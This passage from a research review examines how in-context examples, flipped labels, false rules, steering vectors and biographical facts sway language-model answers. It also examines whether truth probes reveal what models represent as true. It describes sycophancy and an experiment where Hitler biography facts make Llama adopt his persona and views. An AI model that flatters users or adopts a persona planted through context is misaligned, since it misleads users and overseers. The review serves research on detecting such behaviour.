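An increase of 5.91 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 370, and an increase of 2.95 multiplies them by about 19. Qwen's much larger numbers reflect saturation, since its probabilities could jump from almost 0 to almost 1. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a reliable source by 53% when the source was correct and by 40% when it was incorrect, so it weakened the useful updates more. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% for correct sources and 36% for incorrect ones.

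Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as those chosen for sycophancy. Repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%. The overlap is therefore real but partial, so a method might be able to reduce sycophancy while keeping useful updating. It is unclear whether the overlap is similar in models as capable as Opus 5, because the method requires access to the weights.

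Pruning did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as flattering feedback on a user's poems or excessive support for a user's side in a personal conflict. It also had little effect on learning from examples. When Llama had to work out from eight labelled film reviews which of two made-up labels meant "positive", it classified new reviews correctly 90% of the time before pruning and 88% after.

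## Experiments with examples placed in the context

A model that sees two wrong answers before a question about sound could learn the answer format (one word, yes or no), the task (science questions, or perhaps science questions answered wrongly), the kind of speaker who is answering, and the two false claims themselves, about ice and the Moon. If the model then answers that sound travels through a vacuum, a researcher needs to know which of these produced the answer.

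Most experiments use classification tasks, where each example pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". Researchers can change the labels without changing anything else.

### Wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models of up to 175 billion parameters 16 examples at a time from 26 datasets. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. It fell more when they used random English words as labels (5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way) or took the example texts from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points in most tests). The models seemed to use the examples to identify the available labels and the kind of text to expect, but could already match texts to labels without them.

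Random labels are a mild test because, with two possible labels, about half the examples get the correct one by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that models usually did significantly worse when the labels were flipped.

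In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in up to 32 examples per question, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models stayed near or above 50%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions further trained on instructions did not fall below chance.

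Model size does not fully determine whether a model follows flipped labels, though. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight flipped examples in each of eight tasks. Its average accuracy was 53%, compared with 79% after correct examples and 70% with none. On one set of film reviews it scored 47%, so it followed the flipped labels about half the time. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped tasks from examples. The number of examples and the choice of task probably explain some of the disagreement.

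When a model labels a glowing review "negative" after 32 examples with flipped labels, it has probably learned that "negative" means praise in this task, rather than inferred that the reviewer hated the film. In survey researchers' terms, the examples have changed how the model interprets the question.

### False examples about known facts

The laws of physics, unlike labels, are not conventions that a user may change. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 problems about science, mathematics, history and computing. Each contains a false rule, several examples that apply it consistently, and a question whose answer under the rule differs from the textbook answer. The problems include hints that the rule has no authority, such as calling it a personal theory, but no statement that it is false.

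Li and colleagues counted the answers that matched either the textbook or the rule. The textbook answer made up 55% of these for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% for Kimi K3 and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the worked examples had much more influence than the statement of the rule. Removing the examples raised the share of textbook answers by 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement raised it by only 8. The models could have answered many of these questions correctly, since they did so once the examples were removed.

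Li and colleagues treat every answer that follows the rule as a mistake, but someone who supplies a rule and several worked examples may well want the model to apply the rule again, whatever its merits. The scores measure how often models treat the context as a request to do so, not whether a model that applied the rule also took it to be true.

### Answers in the middle of the computation

If false examples change only a model's report, the correct answer might still be present inside the model. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for it in 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. They used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 examples, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong. In the wrong sets, every text of one class got the same wrong label. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label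 that the examples had assigned, so it was copying a pattern and not merely getting confused.

To read an answer partway through, Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. At the last token of the context, each layer adds to the model's list of numbers, h. After the final layer, L, the model rescales the list (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every possible next token:

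scores = W · LayerNorm(h_L)

A higher score means a higher probability. The logit lens applies the same formula to the list after some earlier layer ℓ, replacing h_L with h_ℓ. The result is the answer the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training. Halawi and colleagues consider it a stricter test because the answer has to be in a form that the model itself turns into output.

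True and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to keep rising with true examples but fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model.

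The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for three of the models, with and without their late layers.

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J improved by much, and the change in GPT-NeoX was within the margin of error. In GPT-J, the gap between true and false examples shrank from 28 points to 16 but did not close, so the false examples had already had some effect by layer 16.

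Most of GPT-J's improvement came from removing its late attention heads, the components that draw in information from earlier tokens. Removing only these heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing the other late components left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that copy false labels. In a toy task where the examples labelled vegetables as "sport", one head attended, at the word "beet", to the labels that followed tomato, garlic and kale. They picked the five heads that did this most strongly and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 39%, with little loss of accuracy after true examples. Removing five random heads instead barely reduced the gap.

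Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but gives the wrong one. Their results support part of this. GPT-J's answer changed, but its middle layers still contained information about the correct label, in a form that it could have given as output. A wrong answer after false examples is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost or revised the information behind the right one.

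It is less clear that the middle layers contain an answer that the later layers override. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers did no better than chance after false examples. They take this as evidence that the model had not simply learned new names for the classes, since real words and letters would then have given similar results. But the result is also consistent with the middle layers only linking words of praise with the word "positive" before the model has used the examples to work out the task. Stopping at an earlier layer also helped on most datasets when the examples were true, so late layers can make answers worse even when there are no false examples to copy.

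Later tests on newer models give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 12% across the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 of 16, and never by layer 14. However, Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every animal would have produced the same score. This is hard to dismiss because the model's final accuracy was only 49% even with balanced labels. Liu also copied activations from runs with balanced labels into five layers of the misled model, which recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog". This shows that those layers carry the effect of the examples, but not that the model had identified the dog beforehand.

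Li and colleagues found neurons in the last few layers of Qwen3-4B that became more active after false examples and favoured the false answer. Resetting these neurons to the values they had without the examples moved the model only slightly towards the textbook answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies factual errors that models make without misleading examples, and reports that the right answer can be readable in the middle layers even when the model outputs a wrong one. This pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is going along with its context.

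### Examples as evidence about the speaker

False answers are also evidence about who is giving them, and probability theory specifies how strong that evidence is. Suppose the hypothesis "this speaker answers falsely" starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that such a speaker gives false answers 95% of the time and an ordinary speaker does so 5% of the time. Each false answer is then 19 times as likely from such a speaker as from an ordinary one, so it multiplies the odds by 19. The odds are 19 to 99 after one false answer, 361 to 99 after two and 6,859 to 99 after three.

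| False answers in the context | Probability that the speaker answers falsely | Probability of "yes" to the question about sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% |

The last column is for a hypothetical model that remains certain that sound cannot cross a vacuum. After two false answers, about ice and the Moon, it will probably answer "yes" anyway, because it is predicting what this speaker would say, which requires no change in its belief about sound.

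Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that real models respond to examples in roughly this way. They assume that the model weighs a latent concept c, such as a speaker with a certain personality, against its absence c′. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a context x:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

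The first bracket is the prior odds, 1 to 99 in the example, and the other is the strength of the evidence, a factor of 19 for each false answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If Λ is the logarithm of the odds, the probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−Λ)). As Λ rises steadily, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, steeply around 50%, and then levelling off.

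The account also covers steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues made such vectors by taking the average activations for contexts that express a concept and subtracting the average for contexts that do not. Their full equation is

Λ = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. The exponent α makes later examples count for less, an effect that earlier studies of models had found. The example above has b = −4.60, γ = 2.94, α = 0 and no steering. With α = 0.5, three false answers would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 62% instead of 99%. Steering adds the same amount to Λ whatever the context contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe it as a change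 in the prior. A steering vector with am = 2.94 would raise Λ as much as the first false answer does.

Behaviour tips from one concept to the other when Λ = 0. Solving for N gives the number of examples this takes:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For the false speaker, N* is about 1.6, so the second false answer makes the difference.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that the model does not normally adopt, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each example was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement, followed by the answer that fitted the persona. They varied the number of examples up to 128 and steered the model at different strengths. They fitted a, b, γ and α to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at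 the others. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for the model's probabilities and 0.97 for the tipping points.

This very good fit supports the claim that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence that the model is doing Bayesian inference, because the equation has the form of an ordinary logistic regression. Any process that added the two influences together would fit equally well, whether or not b is really a prior. The equation also describes averages over many questions rather than individual answers. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

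Steering can also change more than the property it targets. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) showed Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random around some average. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution the numbers came from. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700, the predictions at the halfway point were centred on 500 but spread far too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to correct. A single straight direction therefore only approximates what the model had inferred from its examples.

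The equation also works only when the evidence in the context comes in similar pieces. An article about sound in a vacuum, for example, has no obvious N. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) note in *Stories in Space* that the amount of evidence in ordinary prose varies enormously with the text, which makes its accumulation hard to model directly.

### Properties that a Bayesian learner must have

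Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that models fail a basic requirement. Imagine a drug trial with results for 50 patients, listed in no meaningful order. A learner could predict the next patient's result straight away, or could first make up results for 49 more patients and then predict the one after that. Made-up results contain no new information, so on average the two predictions should agree. In symbols, for any later position k,

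p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

This is the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner who regards the order of the data as irrelevant must have it.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, on artificial data. Given 50 zeros and ones, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with written records of patients' symptoms and diseases. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data, and with more data its uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would.

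These results rule out the claim that the tested models are exactly Bayesian. They are weaker evidence against the account of Bigelow and colleagues, which concerns average responses to examples that a researcher supplies. When a model generates its own data, small errors accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model that errs with probability p at each step makes at least one error in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is 63% if p is 1% and m is 100. The exponent α, however, already departs from the simple Bayesian calculation, since a learner who treated the examples as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first.

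Liu raises another objection, based on examples with the nonsense labels "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". After these examples, four models gave the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat such varied nonsense as uninformative and rely on the meaning of the text instead. This is not convincing, because eight nonsense labels in a row are strong evidence that the next label will be nonsense too, even though they provide very little information about dogs.

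### Biographical facts that evoke a persona

The accounts so far suggest that examples could change a model's answers on subjects the examples never mention, provided they identify a speaker. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested this with facts from Adolf Hitler's biography. Each example paired a question with a first-person answer, such as one saying that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. The facts covered things like favourite music and daily habits, and no single fact was harmful or identified him.

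The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B for its name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names. With about six facts in the context, half of its answers matched Hitler's, and with 15, nearly all did. The share rose along an S-shaped curve that the equation of Bigelow and colleagues fitted well. For GPT-4.1, the share rose similarly but levelled off at about 90%.

The model's views changed along with its name. Berczi and colleagues asked five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate how acceptable the answers were from 0 to 100. Llama's score fell from about 92 to between 20 and 53 (the researchers give different figures). On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 fell only to between 70 and 80 on the original five. Since the examples contained no political or moral opinions, the most plausible explanation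 is that the model answered differently because it had taken on a different identity.

The model could also learn from formatting which character should answer. The researchers mixed biographical facts enclosed in special tags with untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. When the next question had tags, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time, and without tags it stayed closer to the assistant. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. Two researchers could therefore ask the same question after the same facts and get the views of two different characters, depending on whether the question was tagged.

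Another experiment fits the idea that training sets a prior which examples then have to overcome. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then gave it examples of an assistant explaining that it was an AI. These examples undid 68% of the drop in its ratings after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

The method does not work with every kind of fact. Even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds produced almost no change of persona, although training on the same material does produce one. Facts about American presidents and the Terminator films did have an effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character already familiar from the model's training text.

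A reader who tried to repeat the experiment with all the facts in a single message found that Llama sometimes said the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that personas evoked by examples are "largely role-play", because models recognise that the user wants a character and try to work out which one. This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that the gap between what a model says and its probe scores is similar for biographical examples and instructions.

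## Probe experiments on context and the internal representation of truth

A gap between a model's answers and its probe scores suggests role-play only if the probe measures what the model represents as true. The probe in the "opposite day" exercise apparently did not measure this. Knowing how researchers build probes and what else probes can detect helps in interpreting such results.

### Building a probe from labelled statements

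In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes for Meta's Llama 2 models. They started with simple true and false statements on a few topics, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations in a single layer at the final full stop.

They chose that position after an experiment in which the model had to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the statement pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", so information about the whole statement seemed to collect there.

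The simplest way to turn these recordings into a probe is to subtract averages. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the truth direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The probe gives a new statement with activations x the score

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

where θ·x multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Suppose a model used only two numbers per token and, once the overall average had been subtracted, true statements averaged (2, 1) and false ones (−2, −1). Then θ = (4, 2). A statement with activations (1, −1) has θ·x = 4 − 2 = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true.

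A common alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's direction until it separates the training statements as well as possible. If another property, such as topic, partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression may tilt the direction to avoid it. This separates the training statements better but moves the probe away from the direction that represents truth.

The important test is on topics absent from the probe's training data. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with 97% accuracy in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this with the 49% scored by a classifier given only the wording of the statements. The probes had therefore found something in the activations beyond word choice.

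A probe can do worse on statements similar to its training data than on statements about a new topic. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" classified only 7% of sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" correctly. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe had learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses between the two sets, perhaps whether the bigger number comes first. The larger model's probe scored 55%.

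Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They asked it to label Spanish translations as true or false and added the direction to its activations for the false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations moved the labels for false translations 85% of the way to the labels for true ones. The logistic regression direction moved them only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

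### Finding a direction without labels

Labelled statements don't help with questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes/no question, the researchers write one version of the text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then look for a direction whose scores, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, make this quantity as small as possible on average:

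L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because without it a probe could score everything 0.5 and reduce the first term to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both scores at 0.5 it is 0.25, and with both at 0.9 it is 1.45. The probe's probability that the answer is yes is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

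Across five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labeled data. Its accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of the models' own answers.

Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the context. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that UnifiedQA's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones even when the model's own answers got worse.

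However, the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe would have looked just as accurate if all its scores had reversed. The result shows that the information was still present after the misleading examples, but not that its direction stayed the same.

### What else a probe might detect

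Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who later set out the four standards for belief, tested probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements about animals, companies and other topics. One probe classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly, but only 40.8% when the statements were negated. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised the accuracy on negated statements to only 52.6%.

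A probe would behave this way if it detected how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. One remedy is to train the probe on statements together with their negations, which improved accuracy on other negated statements in Marks and Tegmark's tests.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements about cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the kind they were trained on, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. This explains some failures of probes on negated statements, though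 probably not those that Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used layers near the end of their model. Their probes were also small neural networks rather than single directions, and Marks and Tegmark considered their statements confusing.

Probes may be detecting likely text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this with non-factual passages that ended in either a very likely or a less likely word. Probes trained on these passages did worse than chance on statements where truth and likelihood differ. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. Truth probes are therefore not simply measuring likelihood. But adding the "likely text" direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model 70% of the way towards labelling false translations as true, so a direction that steers the model's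 answers does not necessarily represent truth.

Separating truth from common opinion is harder. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would pass the same tests. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right.

Another weakness of contrast-consistent search is that its loss does not depend on which answers are true. Suppose each question comes with a user's opinion, and a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the user favours yes, and the reverse when the user favours no. Its loss is zero even if the user is always wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that the method may find whichever feature is most prominent, and a user's opinion could easily be more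 prominent than the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes only the difference between "Yes" and "No", and proposes a different normalisation to remove other distracting features.

Even a neutral instruction can change a model's truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the original one. A probe trained on the statements alone then failed in some layers and worked in others. This is a serious problem for experiments on context, because a probe's score can change even when the added text contains no information about the statement. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable.

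### Premises before a statement

If a probe measures something like belief, its scores should change only in response to relevant information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. They measured the probe's score for a hypothesis, a statement that a particular answer, such as December, is correct. The hypothesis followed premises, such as the statement that December falls in New York's winter.

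The researchers described the premises as correct or incorrect, replaced them with true but unhelpful statements, or scrambled them into random letters. They compared each version with the hypothesis on its own. They trained some probes on hypotheses without premises and others on hypotheses that followed premises described as correct.

They then calculated four error scores, each relative to the effect of the real premises. If a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.70 after the real premises and 0.64 after scrambled ones, the error for scrambled text is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7. It should be zero, since random letters contain no information about New York. The error for unrelated premises is calculated the same way.

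The remaining two errors depend on what the model does with a premise. If it takes the text at its word, calling a supporting premise incorrect should lower the hypothesis's score. This follows from the rule

P(h) = P(q)P(h | q) + P(not q)P(h | not q)

which makes the probability of hypothesis h an average of its values with premise q true and with q false. If one value is above the average, the other must be below it. The third error measures how far a rejected premise moves the score in the same direction as an accepted one. Alternatively, the model might judge the premise for itself, in which case it should not matter whether the text calls the premise correct. The fourth error measures how much it does matter. Either policy is reasonable, so a probe needs a low score on only one of these two.

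The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, using the layer where each probe was most accurate. Hypotheses without premises scored about 0.50 on average.

| Readout | Accuracy after correct premises | Supported hypothesis, premises "correct" | Supported hypothesis, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted hypothesis, premises "correct" | Error, scrambled | Error, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
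| Model's own answer | 80% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 89% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 93% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 89% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 96% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

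Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. But scrambled and unrelated text also had large effects, ranging from about half the size of the real premises' effects to the same size. The scrambled premises still ended in "is correct" or "is incorrect", the same words that appear in the hypothesis, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern.

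Calling a premise incorrect mostly cancelled its support, but did not turn it into evidence against the hypothesis. In a second dataset, the premises and hypotheses described a picture that the model could not see. For example, a description of four children playing in some water supported the hypothesis that the children were wet. The difference-of-means probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses a higher average after a description presented as incorrect (0.65) than after one presented as correct (0.61). This is strange because a rejected description gives some hint of what the picture might show, but should not be stronger evidence than an accepted one. When the training data included premises, the averages were 0.77 after an incorrect description and 0.92 after a correct one.

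Schouten and colleagues found no layer where the probe's output was unaffected by the premises and still classified hypotheses better than chance. Such a layer would hold the model's view of the hypothesis independent of context. They also compared two versions of OLMo-7B. Whether the text described a premise as correct had more effect in the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training may therefore make a model more likely to represent the preceding text as true.

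The researchers tested whether the direction plays a part in reasoning by editing the premises' activations in Llama-2-13B. In layers 8 to 14, they moved the activations of premises that the text called correct towards "false", without changing the words. The scores of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by about 10 percentage points at most, and the scores of contradicted hypotheses rose. Directions found by logistic regression had less effect than those found by difference of means. So the model uses a premise's position along this direction to place later statements along it, although the small effect suggests that other information matters too.

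Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes do not justify attributing beliefs to models. The incoherence could come from the probes or the model, but a flaw in any one kind of probe is a less likely explanation because they tested several. Their results show that context changes more than the final answer, but we can't tell from them how much of the change in a score is a response to evidence.

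### How context changes the direction

A fixed probe can fail after new text because the statement's representation has moved along the truth direction or because the direction itself has changed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured changes in the direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers instructed each model to write one continuation that supported a statement and another that refuted it. For each statement, they computed a "truth vector" by subtracting the activations before the false continuation from those before the true one. They then repeated this with a relevant passage in the context.

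They then measured the angle between the two vectors and compared their lengths. An angle of 0° means context left the direction unchanged, and 90° means the two directions are unrelated. In all four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle ones, reaching its lowest point near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. It then levelled off or rose, and never reached zero.

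Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training changed the angle more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting passage produced an angle 13° to 22° larger than various kinds of random text did. For SmolLM3-3B, the difference was only 2° to 5°.

The length of the truth vector does not follow the same pattern. The table shows its length in the final layer relative to its length without context.

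| Model | Passage contradicts training | Passage agrees with training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.26 | 1.16 |

In three of the four models, agreeing context lengthened the vector more than conflicting context did. Adarsh and colleagues' general claim that conflicting context causes larger changes therefore holds for the vector's angle but not for its length.

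It is also doubtful whether these vectors represent truth. The measurements describe how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That difference may well involve truth, but it also involves following an instruction. The measurements do not depend on which statements are true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a single statement would reverse both vectors and leave the angle and the lengths unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the geometric changes and changes in the models' probabilities for "True" and "False", so a large angle does not mean that the model has changed its answer.

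### Why a truth direction might form

Language models are trained to predict text, which is often false, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth at all. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page containing the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat. If a model represents the first claim as false, it can better predict the second.

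The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles, using only the events that annotators had labelled certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of these events were labelled false. If they were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would have two events labelled false without containing a false statement.

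The stronger evidence comes from small models trained on artificial text. Each example contained two subjects with an attribute each, like "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Knowing which kind of example it is reading saves the model, on average, up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of information when it predicts the last attribute. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

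Even that small benefit was enough for a direction separating true from false examples to form. With 99% true examples, the model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of training, and the direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was wrong. No such direction formed when every example was true.

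The model distinguished true statements from false ones by comparing the attribute it had stored with the one in the text. When the two matched, parts of the activations cancelled out. The model then rescaled its activations to a standard size, which made true and false statements linearly separable and made the model more confident after a true statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the predicted behaviour in Llama-3-8B. After two false sentences, the correct ending of a new sentence was about 4.6 times less likely than after two true ones. Moving the activations towards "true" tended to raise the correct ending's probability, even though the false sentences were still in the context. The direction therefore seems to affect how far the model matches the truth or falsity of the preceding sentences. The researchers present this mechanism as one way a truth direction could form,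 and real models may have others.

If this account is right, a truth direction carries information about the text as well as the world. The model uses knowledge of the world to detect a false statement, and detecting it improves the model's prediction of the text that follows. After the wrong answers about ice and the Moon, a probe on the next statement might therefore measure how well that statement fits the surrounding text. In an encyclopedia, the statements that fit the text are nearly always the true ones, so a probe trained on ordinary facts cannot distinguish fit from truth.

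This would explain why the probe followed the reversed answers on "opposite day", but not why contrast-consistent search still separated right from wrong answers after misleading examples, or why relevant premises usually moved Schouten and colleagues' scores in the right direction. A model may well represent both what is true and what suits the text, and a probe may pick up a mixture of the two that depends on the probe's training examples.

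### When a probe and a direct answer disagree

In Schouten and colleagues' picture task, the model's answers were 62% accurate, while the best probe reached 95%. Part of this gap may arise because the probe learns from labelled examples, while the model answers without them. Still, the probe could only reach 95% if the activations contained information that the model fails to use in its answers. Poulis and colleagues describe work by Kevin Liu and others that found three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs. In that work, the probes' probabilities were often more realistic when the model was uncertain.

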